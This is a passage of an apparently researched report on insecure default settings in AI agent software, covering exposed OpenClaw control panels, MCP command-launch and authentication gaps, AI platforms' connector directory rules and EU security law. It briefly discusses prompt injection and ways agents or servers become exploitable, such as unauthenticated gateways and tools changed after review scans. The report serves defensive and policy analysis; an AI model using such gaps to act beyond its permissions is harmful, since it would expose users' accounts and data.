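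OX's estimate of the scale, more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, is less convincing. Patch Day Alert considers the download figure plausible but unverified. More importantly, an application is open to this attack only if its developer lets untrusted people or text influence the launch command, and download counts don't measure that.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a client that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the user the full command and get explicit approval before running it. It recommends, but does not require, running the server in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network. The approval rule helps users who read and understand the command, but it can't help if an attacker changes the settings without triggering the prompt.

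In July 2026, eight months after OX began filing its reports, the policy still made whoever runs a server with reduced privileges responsible for isolating it. But the maintainers haven't closed the subject. The Model Context Protocol project lists isolation of stdio processes as a shared topic for its security and transport groups.

### OpenClaw's login requirement

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's machine and can act through their email, calendar and other accounts. Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw a few days later. Users control the agent through its gateway, a program with a web control panel. The gateway's safety depends on its defaults for which network connections it accepts and whether it requires a login.

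On 25 January 2026 a security researcher identified hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that were open to the internet. According to MITRE (2026), this exposure gave access to credentials and allowed commands to run. The next day OpenClaw's developers tightened the check that stops the gateway from accepting outside connections without a login, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), a review of one company's internet scan. Version 2026.1.29, dated 30 January, removed the option to run the gateway without authentication, which the release notes list as a breaking change (OpenClaw, 2026).

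The default changed five days after the disclosure, but the developers may have had other reasons for changing it. The same release fixed a separate flaw that researchers had found in late January and that let a malicious website steal a user's login token, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. The developers had also started tightening other defaults before the exposed panels became news. Version 2026.1.8, for example, let only authorised senders give the agent slash commands, according to OpenClaw.

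It is less clear when the login requirement began to cover connections from the same machine. The release notes mention no general exception for them, but the *STRIKE Report Analysis* examined a version from early February and described skipping the login on localhost as a deliberate choice. A later change by the contributor gumadeiras, in *Security*, made the gateway generate and save a token at startup if the owner hadn't set one, so owners got the safe setting without doing anything. It also restored the option of no authentication, but only for localhost and only if the owner explicitly selects it.

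By October 2026, OpenClaw's gateway listened only on localhost by default on an ordinary computer, according to *Network exposure*. In a container, it listened on every network interface by default, because other machines and containers couldn't reach it otherwise. It would not start in that mode unless a login was configured. It also rejected blank passwords and the sample secrets from published examples. OpenClaw's *Security* calls the container setting a deliberate exception.

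That exception probably explains why sources disagree about the original default. According to Techzine, the security company SecurityScorecard said that OpenClaw automatically listened on all interfaces, including the public internet. The *STRIKE Report Analysis* says that only the set-up for Docker, a popular container system, did this. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* also describes the ordinary default as local.

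### How researchers counted exposed instances

The published counts of OpenClaw instances on the internet range from about 21,000 to more than 135,000:

| Date in 2026 | Scan by | Count | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Titles of control panel pages |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | More than 30,000 | Instances seen during the whole period |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Site icons, certificates and domain names |
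| 12 February | SecurityScorecard | More than 135,000 | Later figure from its continuous scanning |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 | Several features of each instance's replies |

Cruz reports the Bitsight figure in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, and Constantinescu (2026) reports the figure for 12 February in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. The website longform.social reports the March count and attributes the gap between the two companies' figures to differences in timing and method.

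Some of the early growth was real. Censys saw the number of instances rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. But changes in search methods also raised the totals. SecurityScorecard first searched by page title and found 24,034 instances, then added icons and certificates in a later search. In January, Censys searched for the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed any panel that already had the OpenClaw name.

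Totals also depend on what is counted and when. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 instances per address. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* points readers to a dashboard that updates every 15 minutes, so two articles published on the same day can give very different totals.

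These totals don't measure how many agents strangers could control. Censys found that most of the instances it could reach still required a token. To measure the insecure default, a survey would have to count the instances that didn't require one.

SecurityScorecard's data gives a rough idea of how quickly people updated. On 9 February, 78% of the instances it found still had the Clawdbot or Moltbot name, so they predated the login requirement released ten days earlier. If every instance was running an old version on 30 January, the hazard formula gives a half-life of about four weeks for the share of old versions. Owners probably updated more slowly than this, because many new users were arriving and would normally have installed the latest version, which also reduced that share.

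Attackers have shown interest in OpenClaw, but it's hard to tell how many have broken in through an exposed gateway. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity, but that doesn't show that attackers got in through OpenClaw. A decoy system run by the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded 52 searches for OpenClaw and other AI tools between 10 March and 13 April. Claw Times describes an offer to sell access to a chief executive's computer, including the unencrypted files that OpenClaw kept there. Those files made the computer more valuable to attackers, but the seller may have got in some other way.

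### What preceded each change

| Case | Insecure default | Event before the response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | Password not required, often open to the network | Attacks on tens of thousands of databases | Announcement of a new default after 306 days |
| MCP Inspector | Proxy launched commands without a login | Researchers' disclosure | New default within 99 days |
| Local command launch in MCP | SDK runs the command it receives | More than 30 disclosures | Same default eight months after the first reports |
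| OpenClaw | Gateway could run without a login | Disclosure of hundreds of open panels | New default after 5 days |

The most destructive of these events, which involved MongoDB, had a slower effect than the Inspector and OpenClaw disclosures. Inspector and OpenClaw were young products whose developers supplied both the control page and the program behind it, so they could add a token to both in one release. MongoDB's developers had to consider compatibility with applications that other people had written. Compatibility concerns also made server operators slower than browser makers to respond to POODLE.

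The MCP dispute differs because the two sides disagree about whether there is a flaw. More disclosures of the same kind are unlikely to settle the disagreement. Even a damaging breach might not, since the maintainers could blame the application that let an outsider choose the command, as Anthropic did when OX reported its findings.

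## Requirements set by AI platforms

MCP leaves authentication optional, but an AI company can refuse to list or connect to servers that lack it. Such a vendor mandate doesn't require changing the protocol or agreeing that it has a flaw. Amazon used a mild version when it checked marketplace products for IMDSv2 support, but the best-measured precedent comes from email.

### The 2024 rules for bulk email

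Anyone can write a false address in the "From" line of an email, and three standards help receiving services detect this. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message. With DMARC, the owner publishes a policy for mail that fails these checks: "none" (no special treatment), "quarantine" (treat it as suspicious) or "reject".

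For years, DMARC was available but rarely used. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) put adoption at 4.6% and suggested that large email providers could require anti-spoofing standards for sensitive domains such as banks. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found valid DMARC records for about 45,600 of the million most popular domains, and 78% of those records had the policy "none".

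Google and Yahoo made DMARC compulsory for bulk senders in February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require every sender to use SPF or DKIM, and bulk senders to use both plus DMARC. Marketing messages also need a one-click unsubscribe option. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* sets the bulk threshold at 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. Yahoo refuses to publish a threshold, according to the email security site DMARCguard. At first, Google returned temporary errors for a portion of the mail that broke the rules, according to Valimail's *Navigating the New Gmail Sender Landscape*. In November 2025 it began to enforce the rules more strictly, including by permanently rejecting messages.

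Many more domains then published a record. EasyDMARC (2026) surveyed 1.8 million popular domains and found a valid record on 523,921 in 2023, 858,782 in 2025 and 937,931 in early 2026, according to DMARC Report. The share without one fell from 71% to 52% and then 48%. If the surveys were two years and then one year apart, the hazard rate was 0.15 a year across the start of the mandate and 0.09 afterwards. Between 2017 and 2023 it was about 0.05, although the 2017 study used a shorter list of domains. These rates probably understate the effect on bulk senders, because many domains send little or no mail.

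Google and Yahoo both accept "none" as the minimum DMARC policy. DMARCguard quotes Google's guidelines: "your DMARC enforcement policy can be set to none". DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* covers 5.5 million domains, of which 1,670,975 had a DMARC record. Of those, 967,474 (57.9%) had a policy of "none".

Other surveys differ on the share but also find many records that block nothing. Berezin, writing on RIPE Labs, found that 46.9% of domains with a record fully enforced quarantine or rejection, and that this share had slipped over the previous month. The Internet Society put the share with either policy at 64.0% in a different set of domains. Berezin thinks the 2024 rules clearly increased publication, but that much of the internet did only the minimum. Google and Yahoo didn't create the habit of publishing "none", since it was even more common among the few adopters of 2017, but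 they gave owners no reason to change it.

The rules still helped. Google reported a 65% reduction in unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail inboxes, according to DMARC Report. But a domain with the policy "none" gives receiving services no instruction to block mail that forges its name.

A stricter order had a stronger effect. In 2017 the US government told federal agencies to adopt DMARC and move to "reject". Adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026). Agencies are a small group and have to obey, so the same speed is unlikely across the whole web. Still, the two cases suggest that most domain owners do only what a mandate explicitly requires.

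### The rules of four catalogues

AI companies apply their requirements mainly through catalogues of MCP servers. Anthropic has a Connectors Directory (a "connector" is an MCP server that a user adds to Claude). OpenAI has a directory for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, which opened to submissions on 17 December 2025, according to TestingCatalog. Microsoft announced a registry for Windows in May 2025, and it is still in preview. The MCP project launched the official MCP Registry on 8 September 2025, also as a preview (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

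Their written rules in late 2026 compare as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft (Windows) | MCP Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | HTTPS address | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Login | OAuth 2.0 for user accounts, none for public data | Clear request for permissions; OAuth optional | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Ownership | Developer's own assurance | Verified identity | Signed code and package identity | Control of a GitHub account or domain |
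| Tool labels | Title, and read-only or destructive | Read-only, destructive and open-world | Fixed tool definitions, declared privileges | None |
| Review | Automatic scan; functional tests for some | Automatic or manual, then repeated scans | Security testing of interfaces | Minimal |
| Violation | Rejection, or repair to stay listed | Rejection or removal, with appeal | Revocation of signed code | Removal for malware, spam, illegal content or broken servers |
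| Unlisted servers | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Anthropic has the clearest login rule. Under its Software Directory Policy, remote servers that connect to another service and need authentication "must use secure OAuth 2.0". This excludes static keys, but a server that needs no authentication, such as one that reports the weather, can remain open. The rule leaves a gap much like DMARC's "none" policy, because a server with a badly built login, like those that Zhou and colleagues tested, still uses OAuth.

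According to Anthropic's review criteria, Claude can run a tool labelled read-only without asking the user each time, but it always asks before running one labelled destructive. Anthropic rejects tools that mix reading and writing. Missing labels account for 30% of its rejections, according to its FAQ.

Developers write the labels themselves, so a false label could remove a confirmation that the user needs. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and lists it as "Community" by default. Reviewers try out every tool only for the "Verified" label, and Anthropic warns that even this review "isn't a security audit". Anthropic tells developers in its policy to verify that they control the addresses their software uses, but it doesn't ask for technical proof that they own the domain.

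Existing users can also miss a change to a listing. In Anthropic's example, a provider replaces an address ending in "/sse" with one ending in "/mcp". New users get the new address immediately, but people who added the connector earlier stay on the old one until they remove the connector and add it again. Anthropic's policy recommends Streamable HTTP but still accepts SSE "for the time being".

OpenAI is stricter about identity and follow-up. It rejects plugins (its name for these add-ons) from unverified people or businesses. *10 Things OpenAI Doesn't Tell You About Submitting a ChatGPT App*, by the developer company Drio, reports that the submission form also requires proof of control over the server's domain. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* don't require OAuth, but any login must be "transparent and explicit" and request only necessary permissions.

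After a plugin is published, OpenAI regularly fetches each server's list of tools. New tools stay unavailable until they pass automatic checks, and a changed tool keeps its old definition until the new one passes. These checks cover a tool's description, inputs and labels, but the code runs on the developer's server. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Remote MCP server review requirements* that "Server changes take effect before a scan can discover or approve them." A developer could therefore change what a tool does without changing its description. OpenAI can remove a plugin "at any time and for any reason without notice", though the developer can appeal.

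### Windows and VS Code

Microsoft planned the most extensive requirements for local servers. Its *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025), dated 19 May, listed five conditions for including a server in the Windows MCP registry: signed code, tool definitions that can't change while the server runs, security testing, package identity and declared privileges. Microsoft warned that these conditions might change during the preview.

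Microsoft explains that in the current preview, Windows runs properly packaged servers in a separate session under their own user account. These servers can't read the user's files without consent. MCP itself only recommends this kind of isolation.

The isolation has exceptions. When a user grants access to files, the permission goes to the host application, so every server the host uses gets it. Servers in MCP bundles, another packaging format, can't run in isolation. To run one through the registry, a user has to turn on a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors". Developers can also relax the default checks for testing (Microsoft, 2025). The security company Origin points out that servers don't have to register with Windows.

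In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, employers decide which MCP servers developers can use with Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (18 November 2025) describes two policies, "Allow all (default)" and "Registry only". The second blocks any server missing from the company's own registry. For local servers, however, VS Code checked only the name, which a developer could edit.

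GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* now recommends listing allowed servers in settings that the employer controls instead. The list can specify a remote server's address or the exact command that starts a local one. According to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, the list overrides the registry from VS Code version 1.145, so a server that appears only in the registry stays blocked. This is a strong control for companies that use it, but it is still only at the available stage.

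### The official registry's light moderation

To publish in the official MCP Registry, a developer must prove control of a GitHub account or a domain. This makes impersonation harder but doesn't show whether the server is safe. For servers distributed as container images, the registry also checks that the image is labeled with the server's name. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describe a 2026 flaw that made the registry skip the label check when the image's host was limiting requests.

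In their moderation policy, the registry's maintainers tell users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation" and say they won't remove "Servers with security vulnerabilities". When they do remove a server, they mark it as deleted but usually leave its record available, and other catalogues decide whether to drop it, according to Model Context Protocol. The maintainers prefer to keep the registry open and leave stricter rules to the catalogues built on it. This is reasonable for a volunteer project, but it means the registry, which has the widest intake of any catalogue, puts almost no pressure on developers to change insecure defaults.

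### How many servers the rules reach

Anthropic said in July 2026 that its directory had more than 950 servers. Kraishan counted 21,643 in the official registry in August, so the directory was about 4% of the registry's size. DirJournal (2026) counted 369 connectors on Anthropic's public page on 19 June, which would put the directory at less than 2% of the registry's size. An undated community list, *Awesome Claude Connectors*, has 414. The lower counts may omit some kinds of listing or predate a rapid expansion.

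The registry is an imperfect measure because it includes local servers, abandoned projects and duplicates. In *The State of MCP Registries*, Singh found 1,691 distinct software packages behind a much larger number of entries. Anthropic's 950 would be about 12% of the 7,973 live remote servers that Zhou and colleagues confirmed. A fair guess is therefore 2% to 12% of the servers that researchers can see, and counting private servers would lower that share.

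The share of tool calls that go to listed servers is probably much higher, because millions of people used those servers every day. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the figure.

A listing rule is least likely to reach the most worrying servers. Nobody would submit an internal customer database, like the one Zhou and colleagues found exposed, to a public directory. Anthropic and OpenAI apply their directory rules only to developers who ask for a listing, whereas Gmail applies its rules to mail from every bulk sender and Chrome's cookie switch covered every website. Users can still add an unlisted server to Claude as a custom connector if they have its address, and OpenAI directs developers of private servers to a similar option.

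### The argument over gatekeeping

A platform mandate's main advantage is that few people have to agree to it. Anthropic can change its policy without a new revision of MCP, and it requires developers listed in its directory to comply with "any future changes". Changes therefore apply to servers already in the directory, whereas Amazon's safer defaults did not affect machines that were already running. Thousands of developers then have a commercial reason to make the same change at about the same time.

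That power can also serve the platform's own interests. OpenAI wants plugins to offer functions "not natively supported by the products' built-in capabilities", so it could reject a secure server that competes with ChatGPT. It also refuses unofficial connectors to other companies' services and doesn't allow plugins to sell digital goods. Anthropic excludes servers that transfer money. Some of these rules may protect users, but they give the platforms much more control than a login requirement would. The UK's competition regulator had a similar concern when Google planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome.

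Anthropic replies that listing is free, needs no negotiated agreement and involves "One review process for everyone" (Anthropic's partnership FAQ). This is only partly convincing, because Anthropic automatically picks useful connectors for Verified review, developers can't apply for it, and some features are available only to Verified connectors.

Review also varies between platforms. A server that uses a static key could meet OpenAI's written login rule but fail Anthropic's. Anthropic at least shows users how closely it has reviewed each connector. Testing every connector thoroughly would be fairer, but Anthropic says its Verified review is slower, and long queues would remove much of the speed that makes mandates attractive.

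Developers who fail a review can still reach users through custom connections. That is the best answer to the charge of gatekeeping, but it also lets users connect to servers that meet none of the safety rules. The platforms could reduce this conflict by limiting their commercial conditions to the directory and applying a few technical rules to every connection, such as requiring a login for any server that can change a user's data.

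To apply such a rule, the client would need to know which servers can change data, and it currently depends on developers' labels for this. A refusal by Claude or ChatGPT also would not close an open server to attackers, who can connect with other software. It would only give the owner a reason to add a login, and it would barely affect an owner whose users all work with other clients.

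## Laws on default settings

A law can bind every company that sells in a country, while a platform's rules apply only to developers who want access to its users. Legislators can ban a particular setting, impose a general duty to make products "secure by default", or make companies liable for the harm their products cause. A ban is easy to check but covers only the settings it names. A general duty covers more, but makers and regulators have to work out what counts as secure. Liability doesn't depend on a list of settings, but victims can claim only after the harm has happened.

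### Bans on universal passwords

Makers of cameras, routers and other connected devices often gave every unit of a model the same username and password. ISMS.online's *Are You Ready for the UK's New IoT Security Act* describes how attackers used the Mirai malware to search for devices that still had these factory logins.

California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) in September 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2020, according to the consultancy Pivot Point Security (2020). Its main requirement, set out in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.91.04*, is that a connected device have "a reasonable security feature or features" that suit its function and the information it handles. If people can log in to the device from outside the local network, the law treats its security as reasonable if each unit has its own password or if the device makes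 the user create a new login before first use. A shared factory password is therefore still legal if the device forces the owner to replace it. The current text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* adds another way to comply, through an independently tested security label that follows criteria from the US standards agency NIST.

Only public authorities can enforce the California law. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Passes New Connected Device Cybersecurity Law*, the state's Attorney General is responsible for enforcement, individuals can't sue, and the law sets no specific penalty.

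The UK's rules for consumer products that connect to the internet or a network took effect on 29 April 2024 under a 2022 act. The UK government's page *Regulations* lists three requirements. Makers may not use universal or easily guessable default passwords, and they must publish how to report a security problem and the minimum period for which they will provide security updates.

Makers certify their own compliance, and UK retailers and distributors must check that they have, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *The UK PSTI Act Comes into Effect*. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules. The law firm Cooley's *European Tech Regulation* gives the maximum fine as £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, plus up to £20,000 a day while a breach continues. Products that don't comply can also be recalled.

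Security experts wanted much more than these rules. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* reports criticism that the UK adopted only three of 13 recommendations. But compliance with the password ban is easy to test, since anyone can buy two units of the same model and compare their passwords. California's "reasonable security" standard has no such test, and Pivot Point Security found the law hard to interpret because it was so short.

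It is unclear how much either law changed. Nobody seems to have published counts of devices with universal passwords before and after either took effect, so there is no hazard rate to compare with those for Amazon's instances or old TLS versions. Fines under the two laws, if there were any, seem to have drawn little public attention. Even a before-and-after count would be hard to interpret, because a maker that changes its passwords for California may well sell the same device everywhere, leaving no unaffected market for comparison.

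The stock model at least gives a limit on how fast a ban could work. The insecure share would have a half-life of about five and a half years if every new device complied, owners replaced an eighth of all devices each year, and nobody changed the password on an old one.

Bans on shared passwords would do little for MCP. They apply to devices, and even the UK rules leave out most laptops and desktop computers, according to InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*. More importantly, insecure remote MCP servers usually have no login at all, which these bans don't address.

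### The EU's secure default requirement

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) takes the general approach. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network and are supplied commercially on the EU market. The EU published it on 20 November 2024, five days before Anthropic released MCP.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must supply these products with a "secure by default configuration". Users must also be able to reset a product to its original state, so someone who has weakened the settings can get the safe ones back. The only exception in this requirement is for tailor-made products, where the manufacturer and a business customer can agree on something else. That exception wouldn't cover a standard agent application sold to everyone.

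The Act requires manufacturers to assess their product's risks and apply the relevant requirements, including "appropriate" protection against unauthorised access. It doesn't list secure settings, which allows for tools that are open for good reason, but two manufacturers could reach different conclusions about similar tools.

The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers can't base the acceptable level of risk on their own risk tolerance or costs. If a security requirement conflicts with mandatory interoperability rules, they must document the conflict and find another way to reduce the risk. Developers usually left MCP's protections off for compatibility, but they did so voluntarily, so this allowance probably wouldn't cover them.

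The Act separately bars manufacturers from supplying products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, which may be easier to test. The CVE entries for the TypeScript and Python SDKs made their missing DNS rebinding protection a publicly known vulnerability. A regulator who found an affected SDK version in a new product after December 2027 would only have to show that attackers could exploit the flaw in that product. A regulator would also have the power to decide the dispute between Anthropic and OX Security over local command launch, but that would be much harder because the Act gives no obvious answer.

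Technical standards should make the general duty more precise. If a manufacturer follows an officially recognised standard, its product is legally presumed to comply. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first one to 18 November 2026, nearly two years after the Act became law, and reports that more than 30 are still in preparation. The first standard covers general principles and leaves detailed requirements to standards for particular kinds of product. The Commission's examples include browsers, password managers and routers, but not agents or tool servers.

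National authorities can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They can also restrict a product or have it withdrawn from the market.

### Old versions after 2027

Like Amazon's new defaults, the Act mainly changes what comes onto the market after a certain date. Products already on the market before 11 December 2027 have to meet its main requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date.

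For software, this exemption could last a long time. Orrick explains that the Commission treats software as reaching the market when its manufacturer first supplies it, so later downloads of the same version don't count as new products. A customer could therefore install an agent application in 2028, with its original insecure default, and the application would still count as an old product. The stock model includes that installation in the flow of new systems, but the law doesn't apply to its default.

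An update ends the exemption only if it changes the product's purpose, significantly alters its security risks or affects its compliance with the requirements. Even then, the manufacturer of a product from before the deadline doesn't have to bring the whole product into line. Giving an agent application the power to make payments would probably end the exemption, while a small bug fix wouldn't. Agent software changes quickly, so many products may soon lose the exemption, but abandoned products will keep it because they are no longer updated.

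Once the Act covers a product, the manufacturer generally has to handle its vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time. Where automatic security updates are suitable, they must be on by default, with an easy way to turn them off. These rules could raise the repair rate r as well as make new products safer. But an update that fixes a bug won't necessarily change a setting the customer's other software depends on.

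### Reporting since September 2026

The Act's reporting duty already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. The duty also covers products on the market before the main deadline.

The timetable in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem:

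| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours |
| Full notification | 72 hours |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the full notification |

The reports go through a shared platform to a national response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

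This doesn't require anyone to change a default, but it could make incidents more effective at bringing about changes. If attackers began wiping data through an agent's open control panel, as they did with MongoDB databases, the manufacturer couldn't wait ten months before telling its users how to respond. The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes any weakness of a product that attackers can exploit, which should cover many insecure defaults, but the manufacturer could still argue in a particular case that the panel was working as designed and that owners had set it up badly.

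### Who would have to comply

The Act's effect on agent protocols depends heavily on who supplies the software and how. In four simplified examples, the results from December 2027 would be:

| Example | Role under the Act | Must supply secure defaults? | Possible fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company selling an agent application | Manufacturer | Yes | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| Volunteer's free, open-source MCP server | None | No | None |
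| Foundation maintaining an open-source SDK | Steward | No, but it needs a security policy | None |
| Purely hosted service | Usually none | No | None under this Act |

A company outside Europe that sells an agent application for EU customers to install on their computers counts as a manufacturer, because it supplies the EU market. If one of the application's functions needs the company's own cloud service, that service is covered too. An MCP server that an unrelated business runs isn't part of the company's product, even if the agent connects to it every day.

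Suppose a volunteer publishes the source code of an MCP server and lets anyone use it for free. Orrick reports that, in the Commission's view, neither a donation link nor an option to buy support separately makes this commercial. The volunteer could become a manufacturer by charging for the software, or by making users hand over personal data for purposes such as advertising. Someone who only contributes code to another person's project has no duties.

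A foundation that gives sustained support to an SDK for commercial use would normally count as an open-source software steward, which has lighter duties. The Agentic AI Foundation could be one, depending on its part in running the MCP SDKs. A steward must write and follow a policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, cooperate with authorities, and report some exploited vulnerabilities and incidents. It doesn't have to make the SDK secure by default, and authorities can't fine it for breaking the Act.

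The EU requires companies that build products with an SDK to check its security and make sure the finished product complies. There is a fair argument for giving them this duty, since fining maintainers could drive volunteers and foundations away from widely used software, and the companies earning money from it can better afford the work. The drawback is that many companies may each change the same setting in their own products while the SDK keeps its insecure default, which most developers leave unchanged. Companies could avoid that duplication by asking the maintainers to change the SDK or by contributing the change themselves.

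A purely hosted MCP server, which users reach at a web address and never install, is usually outside the Act because it runs only on the supplier's machines. The Act can still cover it if the same company sells an application that depends on it. A hosted service outside the Act may still face security rules, since European Union lawmakers point to a separate law, the NIS 2 Directive, for cloud services of medium size or larger.

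The Act therefore doesn't cover many of the servers in the internet scans. For example, the exposed customer database that Zhou and colleagues found was meant for internal use, so nobody had put it on the market as a product. Data protection law could still apply to the personal records, but it doesn't set software defaults.

### Liability and the later amendments

The EU also revised its rules on liability for defective products in October 2024. The new directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for certain kinds of harm, including the loss of personal data files, but excludes open-source software supplied non-commercially. This liability would give companies a reason to fix a dangerous default even if no regulator had listed it. Claimants still have to link the harm to a defect, which could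 be difficult when an agent, a server and the user's own settings all contributed. There are no court rulings yet that show how the new rules affect agent software.

From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act allows organisations to bring actions on behalf of consumers when a company's breach of the Act harms consumers' collective interests.

Later EU legislation hasn't moved the Cyber Resilience Act's main dates. In June, the European Parliament (2026) passed a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus, whose title lists the AI Act and laws on aviation and machinery, but not the Cyber Resilience Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records a related provision, in force since 2 August 2026, that aligns the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes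 another change the EU is considering, a single place to report incidents under several laws, which would reduce paperwork but not change a product's settings.

### Official advice on agents

Much of what public bodies have published about agents is voluntary guidance. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, because a language model doesn't reliably separate instructions from data. It advised them to limit the damage a manipulated model could do. In January 2026 NIST asked companies and researchers for information on securing AI agents, which can lead to standards but doesn't set any.

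The European Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act is also non-binding, but it probably has more influence than ordinary advice. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, authorities are likely to use it as their reference point when they apply the Act, so a manufacturer that ignores it takes a legal risk. The guidance includes 67 practical examples (European Commission, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). The Commission may publish more guidance on how the Act and the AI Act fit together, which would help companies whose agents fall under both.

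Governments can also influence settings as customers. EU countries must consider a product's compliance when they buy it, and any buyer can demand stricter settings than the Act does. Without waiting for a new law, a public agency could require a login on every MCP server that handles its data. This would work more like the US order that made federal agencies adopt DMARC, and it would affect only suppliers that want the contract.

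### Slow rules with a wide reach

Legal deadlines arrive slowly compared with changes in agent software. The TypeScript and Python SDKs turned on DNS rebinding protection about a year after MCP's release. The EU's duty to supply secure defaults begins more than three years after that release, and the standards that would explain the duty are mostly unfinished. Manufacturers may change their products early or wait for a clearer rule. Compliance with the payment card industry's deadline was easier to check because the rule named particular TLS versions. Regulation can also delay a change to a default, as happened when the UK's competition authority scrutinised Google's plan for third-party cookies.

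A law can reach a company that sells its own agent directly to customers and doesn't need a listing on a platform run by Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft. It can also require other businesses to check that company's compliance. In the EU, importers must make sure that the manufacturer has assessed its product, and distributors must look for the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that the product complies. Neither check would catch every false declaration, but a platform has no comparable power over products sold elsewhere.

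No one has measured the effect of the EU's secure default rule on agent tools, and compliance can't be tested directly until the duty applies. The reporting rules may produce useful evidence sooner. ENISA must deliver its first report on trends in product security by September 2028. The Commission's first public evaluation of the whole Act is due by 11 December 2030, about six years after MCP's release.

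## Which levers worked across the cases

There are no measurements for the password laws, so they can't be compared with other cases. Eleven other cases have dates, and some also have a count of the systems that are still insecure. In the table, a dash means the step hasn't happened, a question mark means there is no reliable figure, and an asterisk marks a figure that doesn't directly measure the insecure default.

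| Case | Available | Default | Enforced | Removed | Still insecure | Before the largest movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's metadata service | Nov 2019 | 2023–2024, some launches | Where customers choose | – | About 50% of instances (2025) | Amazon's new defaults |
| Cookies in Chrome | Apr 2016 | Feb–Aug 2020 | – | – | 11% of first-party cookies (2025) | Vendor mandate |
| SSL 3 | Jan 1999 | ? | 2014–2015, browsers | – | 1.4% of web servers accept it (2024) | Incident, then vendor mandate |
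| TLS 1.0 and 1.1 | Aug 2008 | 2013–2014, browsers | Mid-2020, browsers | Feb 2022, Chrome | 22% of web servers accept TLS 1.0 (2024) | Software upgrades, then vendor mandate |
| DNS rebinding, browsers | June 2025, for testing | Oct 2025, Chrome | – | – | ? | Browser makers' new defaults |
| DNS rebinding, MCP SDKs | Mid-2025 | Dec 2025–Apr 2026, partly | – | – | ? | Incident (disclosure) |
| Login on remote MCP servers | Mar 2025 | – | – | – | 40.55% of servers (2026)* | No movement measured |
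| MCP Inspector | June 2025 | June 2025 | June 2025, with opt-out | – | ? | Incident (disclosure) |
| OpenClaw | Before 2026 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026, later partly restored | 78% still on old versions (Feb 2026)* | Incident (disclosure) |
| MongoDB | Before 2017 | Late 2017 | – | – | ? | Incident (attacks) |
| DMARC for email | 2015 | – | Feb 2024, bulk senders | – | 77% of popular domains block nothing (2026) | Vendor mandate |

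The shares can't be ranked, because each one measures something different. Even the share for TLS 1.0 depends on which sites are counted. *A worldwide overview on the information security posture of online public services* (2023) found TLS 1.0 on 33.1% of government and similar platforms, while almost no popular site still depends on it. The MCP figure includes servers that are open on purpose.

A percentage also counts every system equally, but one tool that runs commands without requiring a login matters more than hundreds of open weather servers. Padilla found 687 such tools across 640 confirmed servers.

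### Warnings and optional fixes

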